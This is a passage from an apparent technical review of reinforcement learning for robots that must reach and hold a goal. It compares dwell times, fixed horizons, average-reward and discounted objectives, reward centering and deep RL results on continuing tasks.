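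In simulation, this agent also stayed at the goal even though its episodes ended on arrival. The rest of the reward may explain why. The agent earned more on each step the closer the object was to the target and was penalized for using energy, so it had reasons to move gently near the end. But the success condition did not require a gentle arrival, and whatever stability the agent learned in simulation did not transfer to real hardware.

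Their solution was to make success depend on motion as well. The object had to be close to the target orientation and moving and turning only slowly, and the finger joints and commanded actions had to be nearly still. This applies the same near-zero-velocity rule to both the hand and the object.

The finished system also needed a way to tell when to stop. Chen, Tippur and colleagues trained a predictor that estimates the remaining angle from the policy network's internal features. A program stops the hand when both the predicted angle and the latest action are small. With soft fingertips and a table under the object, the hand stopped within 0.4 radians of the target in 79% of tests on shapes from its training set and 55% on new shapes. The researchers suspect stopping at the wrong moment caused more of the errors than turning the object badly. One nearly symmetrical object often ended up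 almost exactly the wrong way round, because its two ends looked alike in the camera images.

### Eight steps in a row

Peeling a vegetable requires a firm hold because the hand has to turn the vegetable, stop, and resist the pull of the peeler before turning it again. *Vegetable Peeling* (Chen, Cousineau and colleagues, 2024) reports that the earlier system, which has the same lead author, held objects too loosely for this.

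They began with a teacher policy, trained in simulation, that received the vegetable's exact position and how far to turn it. Success required the vegetable to be within 0.2 radians of the goal, with every fingertip touching it, for eight consecutive steps, or two thirds of a second at 12 steps per second. They added this dwell time because, with delays and noise in sensing and control, the hand could oscillate around the goal and meet the other two conditions each time it passed.

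A dwell time creates its own problem, because the number of steps the conditions have held becomes a hidden part of the state. Suppose the hand has a 10% chance of losing its grip on each step. If the conditions have held for seven steps, it needs one more and has a 90% chance of success. If they have held for one step, it needs seven more and its chance is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. The vegetable and the fingers can have the same positions and velocities in both cases, so a value network that receives only those has to give both cases the same value, somewhere between the two correct ones.

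The solution is to make the count part of the state. If c is the number of consecutive steps for which the conditions have held, then

cₜ₊₁ = cₜ + 1 if the conditions hold at step t + 1, and 0 if they do not

and success comes at c = 8. Together, the physical state and c contain everything needed to predict what happens next. Chen, Cousineau and colleagues gave the teacher c/8 as an extra input, a number that climbs from 0 to 1 while the hand holds still and falls back to 0 if it slips.

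The teacher could not run on the real hand, which had no reliable way to measure the vegetable's orientation. A second policy, the student, therefore learned to imitate the teacher using only the positions and velocities of the finger joints and a stop signal. The student keeps turning the vegetable while the signal is 0 and should stop and grip it when the signal changes to 1. In training, the simulator set the signal to 1 when the vegetable came within 0.2 radians of the goal. The student then copied what the teacher did from that point on, so its data included examples of holding, which many demonstrations lack.

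The student learned how to respond to the signal but not when it should come. In the tests, a timer sent it after 3.5 or 7 seconds. Chen, Cousineau and colleagues suggest that future work could use a camera to detect when the peeled side has turned over. With the earlier hand, by contrast, a program used a learned predictor to decide when to stop.

The tests used a pumpkin, a melon, a radish and a papaya, weighing between 623 and 848 grams. Motion stopped an average of 0.4 seconds after the signal. To test the grip, a person lifted the vegetable with one hand and checked whether the robot hand came up with it and stayed attached for three seconds. It did in 90% of 80 tests. Three seconds is 36 control steps, more than four times the dwell time in training, so the hand held on for longer than it needed to score. In peeling tests, most grips withstood the peeler, and failures often involved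 small objects that some fingertips couldn't reach properly.

These results show that the whole method works, but not how much the dwell time contributes. The published comparisons vary the reward, the sensor inputs and the type of network, but all of them keep the eight-step rule. Training a version without the rule would have measured its effect directly.

*Survival Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses a dwell time, but it starts from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that models how long an event takes to happen, including cases where the records stop before it does. For a robot, the event is reaching a goal, and the agent learns to reach it soon. The paper points out that an agent trained only on the first arrival has no incentive to slow down or stay. Its revised version redefines the event as k consecutive steps within a small distance of the goal, so an agent that enters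 and immediately leaves has not yet succeeded.

A dwell time is still an achievement goal, because the agent has to complete the k steps only once. A dwell time works if holding for k steps takes the same skill as holding for longer, which seems true of gripping a melon. It works less well if the robot can stay in place briefly without being stable. For example, a pole falling slowly from upright can remain within tolerance for eight steps.

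### A deadline the agent cannot see

With a fixed horizon, the episode continues after the agent reaches the goal, but the designer still has to choose which steps count. In Reacher, the agent received guiding and contact rewards for every step it spent on the target. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) and partner universities instead checked for success at a single moment.

In *Estimator-Coupled Reinforcement Learning for Robust Purely Tactile In-Hand Manipulation*, Röstel, Pitz and colleagues (2023) trained a robot hand to turn objects without vision, using only the positions and torques of its joints. In training, the hand had five seconds to reach each target orientation. If the object was within 0.4 radians of the target at the end of that time, the hand got a new target and continued from where it was. Otherwise, the episode ended. Röstel and colleagues found that this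 rule encouraged the policy to finish in stable, well-controlled grasps. They worked with four shapes in simulation and on the real hand, and the hand could turn a cube to a median of nine targets in a row.

This rule combines two of the five designs. Passing through the target after two seconds does not help if the object has moved on by the fifth, and a poor grasp at that point puts reaching the next target at risk. The reward function rewarded progress towards the target and penalized letting the object or the fingers stray from their starting positions. It had no separate term for staying still.

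A later paper from the same research, *Learning Time-Optimal and Speed-Adjustable Tactile In-Hand Manipulation* (2024), suggests why a check at one moment can affect behavior at every moment. The policy does not observe the time, so as far as it can tell, the episode might end at any step. The paper uses this to explain why the hand turns objects quickly even when nothing in the reward function directly rewards speed. The same reasoning applies to staying at the target, because an agent that cannot tell when the check will come does best to arrive early and remain there until it happens.

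Telling the agent the time limit changes this. In the same experiments, policies that received the horizon length as an input preferred to use the extra time. An agent that knows the deadline can plan to be at the target on that step alone, as Hopper learned to throw itself forward at the end of a timed run. Designers face an awkward choice because hiding the time also hides part of the state, as an unobserved dwell counter does. Hiding it seems to help here, because the designer wants the agent to behave as if any step could be the one that counts.

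The paper also reports results from rewarding the hand for every step the object is at the target, which is the contact reward in a harder setting. Alone, this reward gave lower success rates and slower turning than a reward for progress. Mixing the two produced the fastest policies, which turned objects at about 2.5 radians per second in simulation, compared with 2.0 for the progress reward alone. As with Reacher, a reward that describes the desired behaviour exactly may not be the easiest to learn from.

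### Choosing a rule to suit the goal

In the benchmark *AnyBody* (2025), by Parakh, Kirchmeyer and colleagues, policies control many different simulated robots and must either reach a point or push a block across a line. The benchmark gives reaching episodes a fixed length so that the arm learns to stay at the point instead of touching it briefly, but it ends pushing episodes as soon as the block crosses the line.

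Parakh and colleagues explain that an arm reaching for a point often arrives with some speed left and cannot stop at once, whereas in pushing, success is easy to detect and the robot can stop immediately. Leftover speed also does no harm in pushing, because a block that keeps sliding after it crosses a line is still past the line, while a fingertip that keeps moving after it reaches a point leaves the point behind.

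Paying for staying also made the values harder to learn. In the reaching task, rewards rise sharply once an arm learns to remain at the goal, and this change of scale disrupted the network that estimates values. Parakh and colleagues dealt with it by having the network predict a compressed version of the return,

symlog(x) = sign(x) · ln(1 + |x|)

which leaves small numbers almost unchanged and shrinks large ones. A return of 1 becomes 0.69 and a return of 100 becomes 4.6.

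They also replaced continuous actions with a fixed set of joint movements, including very small ones, because continuous outputs tended to make the arms jitter. A fixed set makes it easier for a network to learn to output zero. On a reaching task with three-jointed arms, their transformer-based policy scored 8.8 without either change, 32.8 with compressed returns, and 64.2 with both. The score is the average reward for being close to the goal over 10,000 steps, relative to a random policy, so it reflects both reaching the goal and staying there.

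These results fit the slow drift that Jang and colleagues measured. A network with a "do not move" action can stay still by choosing it, but no termination rule provides that action. A designer can let episodes continue after the arm reaches the goal and heavily reward holding position, and the arm can still tremble because of how its actions are represented.

### Staying for good as the objective

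Dwell times and fixed horizons require the agent to stay at the goal only for a limited time. Control theorists usually set a stricter standard, in which a controller stabilises a system if it brings the system to a desired region and keeps it there indefinitely.

So and Fan (2023), in *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train policies that must settle a robot in a target region without entering unsafe states on the way. They use an infinite horizon, which is important for keeping the robot in the region. Suppose each step outside the region costs 1, each step inside costs nothing, and there is no discounting. The total is finite only if the robot spends a finite number of steps outside, and so eventually stays inside for good. A robot that slipped out once a minute forever would have an infinite cost. Requiring a finite total therefore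 expresses the goal F G g as a condition on a sum.

The safety requirement complicates the optimisation. Let J be a policy's total cost and let h be its worst safety violation, with h at or below zero if the policy is safe. The aim is to minimise J while keeping h ≤ 0. A common approach adds a penalty for violations and adjusts its weight during training while the policy is also changing, which can make learning unstable. So and Fan instead rewrite the problem in what mathematicians call epigraph form:

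minimise z, subject to min over policies of max(h, J − z) ≤ 0

The new variable z is a budget for the cost. For a fixed budget, the inner problem is to find a safe policy whose cost stays within it. The outer problem is to find the smallest budget for which such a policy exists. Suppose the best safe policy has h = −1 and J = 12. With z = 10, the larger of h and J − z is 2, so the policy fails. With z = 12, the larger is 0, so the policy passes.

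So and Fan's method combines deep reinforcement learning, which solves the inner problem, with neural network regression. They tested it on problems ranging from simple low-dimensional examples to a simulated F16 fighter jet with a 17-dimensional state. They report that it trains more stably than methods that adjust penalties, and it does not need the special problem structure that many traditional techniques require.

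Unlike Reacher's arm, the jet cannot stop and wait at its target, so near-zero velocity would be the wrong condition for ending its episodes. Requiring only a short dwell time could reward a manoeuvre that passes slowly through the target region on the way to a stall. An infinite-horizon objective excludes such manoeuvres without anyone having to anticipate them. In practice, though, training can cover only finite stretches of flight, and most algorithms discount the future, so leaving the region much later has little effect on the objective.

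## What do discounted and average-reward objectives ask for when a task never ends?

Adding up rewards forever works only if the total is finite, as it is for a jet that receives no penalty once it is inside its target region. If a robot receives a reward of 1 for every step at its goal, a policy that stays there and one that is there only every other step both have infinite totals, so the totals can't show which is better. Designers usually avoid this problem by discounting later rewards or by averaging the reward per step. Both objectives can favour staying at a goal, but they differ greatly in how they account for delay and the distant future.

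### Reward rate and bias

The reward rate of a policy is its average reward per step over an endless run:

ρ = lim (1/n) · E[r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ], as n → ∞

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, n is the number of steps, and E is the average over any randomness in the policy and the environment. The limit is what the average approaches as the run gets longer, so the rewards in any finite stretch at the beginning don't affect it.

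Suppose the point mass earns a reward of 1 for each step that finishes at x = 0 and nothing otherwise. The careful policy earns nothing on the first 3 steps and 1 on every step after that. The fast policy that brakes and returns earns nothing on 7 steps in total and 1 on all the others. The fast policy that keeps speeding up earns 1 only once.

| | Careful | Fast, then returning | Fast, then leaving |
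|---|---|---|---|
| Reward rate | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bias from the start | −3 | −7 | 1 |
| Discounted return, γ = 0.99 | 97.0 | 93.3 | 0.98 |
| Discounted return, γ = 0.4 | 0.107 | 0.161 | 0.160 |

Maximizing average reward therefore requires a policy to reach the goal and stay there, but a delay in reaching the goal doesn't lower the average. A policy that wandered for a year before settling at the goal would also have a reward rate of 1. *Implicit Updates for Average-Reward Temporal Difference Learning* (2025) notes the related limitation that the average reward gives no information about which states are better to be in.

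The bias supplies that information. It is the total reward that a policy gains or loses relative to its own reward rate, starting from state s:

h(s) = E[(r₁ − ρ) + (r₂ − ρ) + (r₃ − ρ) + …]

Each step on which the careful policy misses the reward contributes 0 − 1 = −1 to its bias, and each step at the goal contributes 0, so its bias is −3. The returning policy's bias is −7. Biases are comparable only between policies with the same reward rate. For example, the policy that leaves has the highest bias in the table because it earns a total reward of 1 while its reward rate is zero.

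*Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) describes a sequence of optimality criteria that the mathematician Arthur Veinott introduced in 1969. The first compares policies by reward rate, the second also compares their biases, and each later criterion is more selective. The first two are enough for a robot that should reach a goal soon and then stay there.

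A designer can also change the task so that delay affects the average reward. If the target jumped every 100 steps, each time leaving the mass at rest six units away, the careful policy's reward rate would be 0.97 and the returning policy's 0.93. Delay would lower the average because it would recur after every jump, forever.

### The average-reward Bellman equation

A learning algorithm needs a relation between the value of one step and the value of the next. For average reward, this is

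q(s, a) = r(s, a) − ρ\* + Σ p(s′ | s, a) · max q(s′, a′)

where q(s, a) is the relative value of taking action a in state s and behaving as well as possible afterwards. The expected immediate reward is r(s, a), and ρ\* is the best reward rate that any policy can achieve. The sum runs over the possible next states s′, each weighted by its probability p(s′ | s, a), and the maximum picks the best next action a′. There is no discount factor. Subtracting ρ\* on every step keeps the values finite instead.

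At x = −3 with v = 2, the point mass can coast or speed up. Coasting earns 0 and leads to a state from which the mass misses no further steps, so its value is 0 − 1 + 0 = −1. Speeding up reaches the goal immediately and earns 1, but the mass arrives at speed 3 and then misses at least five steps, so the value is 1 − 1 − 5 = −5. An agent that picks the higher value coasts, although both choices are compatible with a reward rate of 1. Methods that learn these values can therefore avoid needless delay, even though such delay doesn't affect their objective.

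The equation determines ρ\* uniquely, but not the q values. Adding 100 to every q adds 100 to both sides, so the equation still holds. This doesn't change which action is best, but it causes problems for neural networks, whose estimates can drift up or down together.

### When the starting state matters

The equation contains a single ρ\*, so it holds only if the best achievable reward rate is the same wherever the agent starts. *Learning and Planning in Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (Wan, Naik and Sutton, 2020) guarantees this by assuming that the process is communicating, meaning that for any two states some policy can get from the first to the second. The point mass qualifies, because the right sequence of pushes can bring it from any position and speed to any other.

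It is enough for the process to be weakly communicating, which is a weaker condition. Such a process has one set of states that the agent can never leave and within which it can get from any state to any other. The agent eventually leaves all remaining states for good, whatever it does.

Many older proofs needed a stricter condition, called unichain, under which every policy must settle into a single set of recurring states. Holding tasks easily violate this, because under a policy that never pushes the point mass, where the mass comes to rest depends on where it starts. Wan, Yu and Sutton (2024), in *On Convergence of Average-Reward Q-Learning in Weakly Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, proved that a family of average-reward algorithms still converges in the weakly communicating case.

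An irreversible fall violates even the weaker condition. If a legged robot can stay upright forever but cannot get up after a fall, the process is not weakly communicating. The best reward rate may then depend on where the robot starts, for example 1 from an upright state and 0 from the floor. *On Convergence of Average-Reward Off-Policy Control Algorithms in Weakly Communicating MDPs* (2022) describes the weakly communicating class as the most general one in which a learning algorithm can guarantee an optimal policy. A robot that has to discover during learning which actions make it fall may be stuck on the floor after its first fall.

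If the accident is unavoidable, the condition holds, but average reward can't rank the policies. Suppose a hand has at least a one in 10,000 chance of dropping a cup on every step, whatever it does, and can't pick it up again. Every policy then has a reward rate of zero, including one that drops the cup immediately. Their biases still differ, since the best policy collects about 10,000 steps of reward before the drop, but an algorithm that only compares reward rates can't detect this difference. Average reward suits a robot that can recover from its failures, or one that a person or a simulator resets after it fails.

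### How far ahead a discount factor looks

A discounted objective rewards both reaching the goal early and staying there, and γ sets the balance between them. With γ = 0.99, the careful policy scores 97.0 and the returning one 93.3, which is the sensible order. With γ below 0.5, passing straight through the goal scores higher than arriving carefully and staying, because the γ² earned by arriving one step earlier exceeds the γ³/(1 − γ) that the careful policy earns from staying at the goal forever.

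Whether a discount factor γ of 0.99 is high enough depends on how often the robot acts. A common rule of thumb puts the horizon at 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 100 steps for γ = 0.99. At 20 steps a second, that is 5 seconds. A ten-minute hold at the same rate lasts 12,000 steps, and the reward on its last step has a weight of less than 10⁻⁵² at the start. A ten-minute horizon would require γ to be about 0.99992.

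An agent with a short horizon can still hold its position for a long time, because the horizon moves forward with each step. When the point mass is at rest on its goal, staying is better than leaving at every step, so the agent stays. A short horizon becomes a problem when the delay between a failure and its cause is longer than the horizon.

Suppose a robot hand controlled at 20 steps per second can take a quick grip that slips after 30 seconds, or spend one more step on a firm grip that never slips. Each step of holding the object earns 1, and a dropped object can't be picked up again. With γ = 0.99, the discounted objective ranks the quick grip higher, at 99.8 versus 99.0, even though the firm grip takes only a twentieth of a second longer. The average-reward objective ranks the firm grip higher because its long-run reward per step is 1, while the quick grip's is 0. The discounted ranking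 is correct only if γ exceeds about 0.992, or about 0.9994 if the quick grip lasts ten minutes.

### The constant inside every discounted value

Raising the discount factor that far makes the values hard to learn. The reason lies in a decomposition that David Blackwell published in 1962 and that Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, use to explain the problem:

v(s) = ρ/(1 − γ) + h(s) + e(s)

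Here v(s) is the discounted value of state s under some policy, ρ is that policy's reward rate, h(s) is its bias, and e(s) is an error term that shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1. Only the bias and the error term depend on the state. For the careful policy at γ = 0.99, the three parts are 100, −3 and about 0.03, which add up to about 97.03.

| γ | ρ/(1 − γ) | Careful | Fast, then returning | Difference |
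|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 7.29 | 5.11 | 2.18 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 97.03 | 93.25 | 3.78 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 997.00 | 993.03 | 3.98 |

The difference between the two policies' values barely changes, but the common offset grows tenfold with each row. At γ = 0.99, a 1% error in the network's estimates is about 1, small enough that 97 and 93 remain distinguishable. At γ = 0.999, the same relative error is about 10, more than twice the difference between the policies. Bootstrapping also builds up the offset slowly from the network's initial values, and differences between states are unreliable until their estimates have all risen by the same amount.

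Reward centering removes the offset by subtracting an estimate of the reward rate, R̄, from every reward. In the simplest version, R̄ is a running average:

R̄ ← R̄ + β(r − R̄)

V(s) ← V(s) + α[(r − R̄) + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The step sizes α and β control how far each estimate moves. If R̄ equals the true rate, the centred rewards average zero, the offset disappears, and V estimates only h(s) + e(s). In the point-mass task, R̄ would approach 1 as the agent learned to hold the goal. The centred reward would then be 0 at the goal and −1 elsewhere, much like a minimum-time reward, except that reaching the goal doesn't end the task, so the agent would receive −1 again if it left.

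A running average of rewards estimates the reward rate of the policy that produced the data, which may not be the policy the agent is trying to evaluate. Naik and colleagues show this with a row of seven states, where stepping off the right end earns 7, stepping off the left end earns 1, and both moves lead back to the middle. A policy that goes left or right with equal probability has a reward rate of 0.25, but when the data came from a policy that went right 70% of the time, the running average settled at about 0.5. If the estimate is wrong by k, every value is off by k/(1 − γ), so an error of 0.25 at γ = 0.99 shifts every value by 25.

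Their second version updates R̄ with the temporal-difference error, the bracketed quantity in the update for V:

δ = (r − R̄) + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

R̄ ← R̄ + ηαδ

where η is another positive constant. When the data come from a different policy, both updates also multiply δ by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for the chosen action. This gives a good approximation of the right policy's rate, provided that the policy collecting the data sometimes takes every action the other one would.

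On a task of admitting customers to a queue, ordinary Q-learning, which learns a value for each action in each state, ended with values of about 268 at γ = 0.99 and 1,434 at γ = 0.999. With centering, the values were 0.42 and 0.51. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) later measured gains from centering with deep networks too.

Kobayashi pointed out that centering is unsafe if episodes end at success, because a constant shift in the rewards can then change which policy is best. In an example from Naik and colleagues, an agent in a grid earns −1 on every step until it reaches the goal. Subtracting the average makes every reward zero, so wandering forever is as good as taking the shortest path.

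### Learning the rate and the values together

An agent can also drop the discount factor altogether. Differential Q-learning, which Wan, Naik and Sutton introduced, keeps a table of values Q(s, a) and a single estimate R̄ of the best reward rate. Each step of experience has four parts:

1. In state s, the agent takes an action a, usually the one with the highest value, and observes the reward r and the next state s′.
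2. It computes the error δ = r − R̄ + max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).
3. It moves the value: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + αδ.
4. It moves the rate: R̄ ← R̄ + ηαδ.

Suppose every estimate starts at zero, with α = 0.1 and η = 1. When the point mass first reaches x = 0, δ is 1, so R̄ and the value of the action that took it there both rise to 0.1. Once the mass is at rest on the goal and the best action is to stay, the current and next states are the same, so their values cancel and δ = 1 − R̄. Each step of holding then closes a tenth of the gap between R̄ and 1, and the updates shrink toward zero as R̄ approaches 1.

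The error in step 2 has no termination mask, so what happens after an arrival always affects the value of arriving. Using δ to update R̄ also matters when the agent explores. A random push that knocks the mass off its goal lowers the rewards for several steps, so a running average of rewards would underestimate the best available rate. The δ for the push already includes the lower value of the next state, so the algorithm can attribute the loss to the push.

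Wan and colleagues proved that R̄ converges to the best reward rate in a communicating process, given suitable step sizes and a solution for the values that is unique up to a constant. The agent must also keep trying every action in every state, without letting any state-action pair fall ever further behind the others. A robot with continuous joint angles cannot literally try every action in every state, so the proof offers guidance but does not guarantee convergence for such a robot.

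The main earlier method, RVI Q-learning (for relative value iteration), subtracts a function of the current values, such as the value of one chosen state-action pair, instead of a separate estimate of the rate. Wan and colleagues tried all 88 pairs on the queueing task. Learning tended to be fast when the chosen pair came up often under a good policy and slow when it was rare. They preferred to estimate the rate directly because a designer would have to know much of the solution in advance to choose a good pair.

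### From tables to neural networks

Hisaki and Ono (2024), in *RVI-SAC*, combined RVI Q-learning with soft actor-critic. For each transition in a random batch of stored experience, the critic's target is

y = r − ξ + Q′(s′, a′)

where Q′ is a slowly changing copy of the critic, a′ is the policy's next action, and ξ takes the place of R̄. (Soft actor-critic also adds a small bonus for keeping actions varied, which this formula leaves out.) The number to subtract comes from the average value of the states in the batch, which avoids choosing a reference state but varies from batch to batch. Noise in that number makes the targets noisier, which makes the values noisier, and so on. Hisaki and Ono therefore move ξ only part of the way towards each new batch average, and in a test on a simulated four-legged robot, learning was much worse without this smoothing.

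The policy update shifts probability towards actions with higher values, exactly as in ordinary soft actor-critic. Hisaki and Ono prove that, if the values are exact, this update never lowers the average reward, where the reward includes the bonus for varied actions.

When the robot falls, the simulator puts it back on its feet, and the agent treats the new starting position as the next state, so the task continues. Each fall also subtracts a reset cost from the agent's reward. A fixed cost is difficult to choose. Hisaki and Ono tried costs of 0, 10, 100, 250 and 500 on the four-legged robot, and 10 worked best. Instead of fixing the cost, their method lets the designer specify how often resets may happen, then raises the cost when the robot falls more often than that and lowers it when the robot falls less often.

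If a reset carries no penalty, it can become part of the best policy. Farrahi and Mahmood ran their continuing version of soft actor-critic on Hopper, the one-legged robot, with its original reward. The agent learned to dive forwards, fall and get reset. This usually gave it a higher average reward than an episodic agent, because a dive is faster than a hop. Its return between resets stayed below 1,000, which is about what the robot would get by standing still. Removing the constant reward for staying upright and subtracting 500 for each fall produced proper hopping.

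The algorithm keeps a discount factor and subtracts a running average of the reward, so it is a form of reward centering rather than a pure average-reward method. In tests, it was less sensitive to the choice of γ than the episodic version, particularly when γ was near 1.

In *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025), Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues use no discount factor and train the reward rate as a separate parameter. To stop all the values from drifting together, they subtract the critic's output at one fixed input, all zeros for the state and action. The penalty for a reset is a slowly updated average of the rewards on ordinary steps, so it scales with the task. On six simulated walking and swimming tasks, their agent learned faster than three earlier average-reward methods and performed better by the end of training. They say that even defining the best reset penalty is an open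 question.

Estimating the reward rate from the temporal-difference error can go wrong in a deep network. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors* (Rojas and Lee, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of this error. The first is the gap between the target and the current estimate, and the second is the change in the estimate after the update, divided by the step size. The two are equal when values are stored in a table, but they can differ in a network, where changing the weights for one state also changes the values of others. For a simple linear model trained on one example at a time, the second quantity is the first multiplied by the squared length of the vector describing the state and action, so a squared length of 50 makes it 50 times larger.

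The convergence proof for differential Q-learning relies on adjusting the estimated reward rate, R̄, by how far the value predictions actually move, but programs normally use the gap between prediction and target. Rojas and Lee found that using the gap could make R̄ diverge on the Atari game Breakout. They instead update the network first, measure how far its predictions for the batch moved, and adjust R̄ by that amount. R̄ then remained stable from three different starting guesses. They have not shown this on a robot task that involves holding a position, and they note that there may be other sources of instability.

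Earlier convergence proofs for learning the values of a fixed policy often assumed a learning rate that shrinks separately for each state according to how often the agent has visited it, which programmers rarely implement in practice. *Almost Sure Convergence of Differential Temporal Difference Learning* (2026) addresses learning without those counts. Shtossel, Shaham and colleagues (2026), in *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs*, consider actions that take different amounts of time, such as a one-second grasp and a ten-second carry. The objective is then reward per unit of time. They argue that the usual ratio of rewards to durations can be wrong when either changes over the agent's life, and they estimate the rate with a modified harmonic mean.

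### Endless loops that cost little

An agent that maximises average reward may never go to its goal. Georgiev and colleagues analyse a robot whose goal, like Toussaint and Hönig's tunnel, sends it back to the start on every arrival. If some loop elsewhere has a lower average cost per step than the trip to the goal, the best policy is to stay in the loop.

On their line of states from 0 to 5, the walk to the goal incurs a total penalty of 15, and staying at 0 incurs a penalty of 1 per step. If the reset counts as a sixth step, repeating the trip forever averages a penalty of 2.5 per step, so the robot does better by never leaving 0. This calculation uses no discounting, so raising γ would not help.

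A bonus for each arrival can fix this if it is the right size. With a bonus B, repeating the trip has an average cost of (15 − B)/6 per step, which is less than 1 only if B is above 9. But the bonus can be too large. Suppose a second route to the goal has a total cost of 18 but takes only four steps, including the reset. Once B exceeds 24, the robot does better on this higher-cost route because it collects the bonus more often. Georgiev and colleagues derive the general range of bonuses for which the best single trip is also the best one to repeat.

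If the robot can instead stay at the goal without penalty, the problem disappears and no bonus is needed. Staying there has a penalty of 0 per step, which is better than 1, and the one-time penalty of 15 for getting there doesn't affect the long-run average. Average reward is a poor measure of speed because a delay in reaching the goal doesn't affect it, and for the same reason a robot maximizing it will accept any finite penalty to reach a good place to stay.

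### Is discounting the wrong objective?

*Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) argues that discounting is the wrong objective for continuing tasks once a network replaces the table of values. Under discounting, a policy is usually called optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state. With a table, such a policy always exists, because the agent can choose its action in each state separately. A network shares parameters between states, so it may be unable to represent that policy.

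Suppose a hand can use only one grip force for everything it holds. A firm grip has a higher value when the hand is holding a melon, and a gentle one when it is holding an egg. Neither policy is best in every state, so the usual definition of an optimal policy does not determine which one the hand should learn. The designer has to decide how much each state counts.

One option is to weight each state by how often the policy visits it in the long run, written d(s). But then the discount factor has no effect on the ranking:

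(1 − γ) · Σ d(s) v(s) = ρ

If the agent's current state follows these long-run frequencies, every later state does too, and the expected reward on each future step is ρ. The discounted sum is therefore ρ/(1 − γ), so for any γ, maximising it also maximises the reward rate. Common algorithms instead choose the action with the highest discounted value in each state, so γ changes their behaviour. In one example from the paper, an agent repeatedly chooses between two routes, one giving a reward of 1 now and the other a reward of 2 after five steps. If both routes take five steps in all, the second has twice the reward rate, but an agent with γ below about 0.84 chooses the first.

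The objective can also weight states by how often the robot starts in them, which makes it well defined for any discount factor. Naik and colleagues object that this overemphasizes the beginning of a task that never ends, and states the agent may never see again. Their objection is strong for a thermostat but weaker for an arm that begins every job from the same folded position.

Defenders of discounting can also reply that a high enough γ gives the right answer. In any process with finitely many states and actions, one policy is optimal for every γ between some critical value and 1, and that policy also maximises the reward rate. For the point mass starting at x = −6, the careful policy is best once γ exceeds a critical value between 0.5 and 0.52, well below the usual 0.99. Naik and colleagues accept the theorem but argue that it is hard to apply, because the critical value depends on how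 long actions take to have consequences, which the designer doesn't know in advance, and because many algorithms become unstable as γ approaches 1.

Reward centering removes much of the second obstacle. Abhishek Naik and Richard Sutton co-wrote both the 2019 paper and the 2024 paper on centering, which keeps discounting in the algorithm but judges the agent by its average reward. This is consistent with the 2019 paper, which argued against using discounting to define the problem but allowed that it might be useful in solving it.

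Choosing the discount factor γ can be difficult in practice. Hisaki and Ono found that soft actor-critic needed γ = 0.999 on Swimmer, a simulated chain of links that propels itself through a fluid, while 0.99 worked better on their five other tasks. Their average-reward method did as well as the better setting on Swimmer without requiring a choice of γ. Adamczyk and colleagues explain such cases by comparing the discount horizon with the time a policy takes to settle into its long-run behaviour. That time is hard to estimate even when the physics is known. None of these tasks required the robot to hold a goal, but a slow slip or a gradually overheating motor would pose the same problem for a robot that had to.

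Discounting sometimes describes the task accurately. Dewanto and Gallagher accept it where people prefer earlier rewards, or where something outside the agent's control may end the task at any moment, such as a person shutting down the robot. In the second case, 1 − γ has to match the chance of a shutdown on each step. For a robot that runs for an hour on average at 20 steps a second, γ would have to be about 0.999986. A constant γ poorly describes the risk of dropping a cup, because that risk depends on how the robot is holding it.

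## How well do deep reinforcement learning algorithms learn in continuing tasks?

In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Yi Wan, Dmytro Korenkevych and Zheqing Zhu of Meta tested how well standard deep algorithms learn in continuing tasks. The algorithms learned reasonably well when the simulator stood a robot up again after each fall, but often failed when there were no resets. Compared with episodic training, continuing training usually produced policies that earned more reward, though some fell much more often.

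The researchers tested SAC, PPO, DDPG and TD3 on simulated robots. DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) trains a critic and a policy that outputs one definite action in each state. TD3 is a later version that trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates. All four algorithms discount future rewards, normally with γ = 0.99, but the researchers scored them by reward rate. They ran each algorithm ten times on each task, for 3 million steps per run, and averaged the reward over the last 10,000 steps.

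### Learning with no resets

Five of the tasks had no resets. For these, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu chose robots that can, in principle, recover from any situation, so that one early mistake could not ruin a whole run. They excluded Hopper, which cannot stand up after a fall, and gave a four-legged robot a wider range of leg movement so that it could right itself after flipping over.

Reacher, the two-jointed arm task, is the most relevant one for holding a goal. The usual version resets both the arm and the target to new positions every 50 steps. The continuing version still moved the target every 50 steps but did not reset the arm. At each step, the reward is lower the farther the fingertip is from the target, so the best policy is to reach each target quickly and stay there until it moves.

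TD3 and SAC learned decent policies in most runs. DDPG also learned decent policies, but they later collapsed in half of its runs, and its average final reward was worse than that of a policy acting at random. PPO's policies failed to reach the targets in most runs.

All four algorithms did reasonably well in most runs of Pusher, where an arm pushes an object to a target and the object's position changes every 100 steps. None of them learned a reasonable policy in most runs of the other three tasks, which were Swimmer, the four-legged robot, and a humanoid that starts lying down and has to stand up.

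To test whether the lack of resets was to blame, the researchers had the simulator return the robot to a starting state with a probability of 0.01, 0.001 or 0.0001 on each step. The table shows the percentage by which the best of these three versions increased each algorithm's margin over a random policy.

| Task | DDPG | TD3 | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 370% | 465% | 1,384% | 9% |
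| Humanoid standing up | 35% | 47% | 201% | 13% |
| Four-legged robot | 37% | 46% | 150% | 34% |
| Reacher | – | 0.6% | 5.5% | 2.5% |
| Pusher | 2.0% | −1.2% | −0.4% | 0.4% |

DDPG has no figure for Reacher because it had no margin to increase. Picking the best of three versions favours resets a little, but not enough to explain the largest gains. Resets made little difference to the other results on the two arm tasks, so PPO's trouble with Reacher must have another cause.

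### Two ways in which resets help

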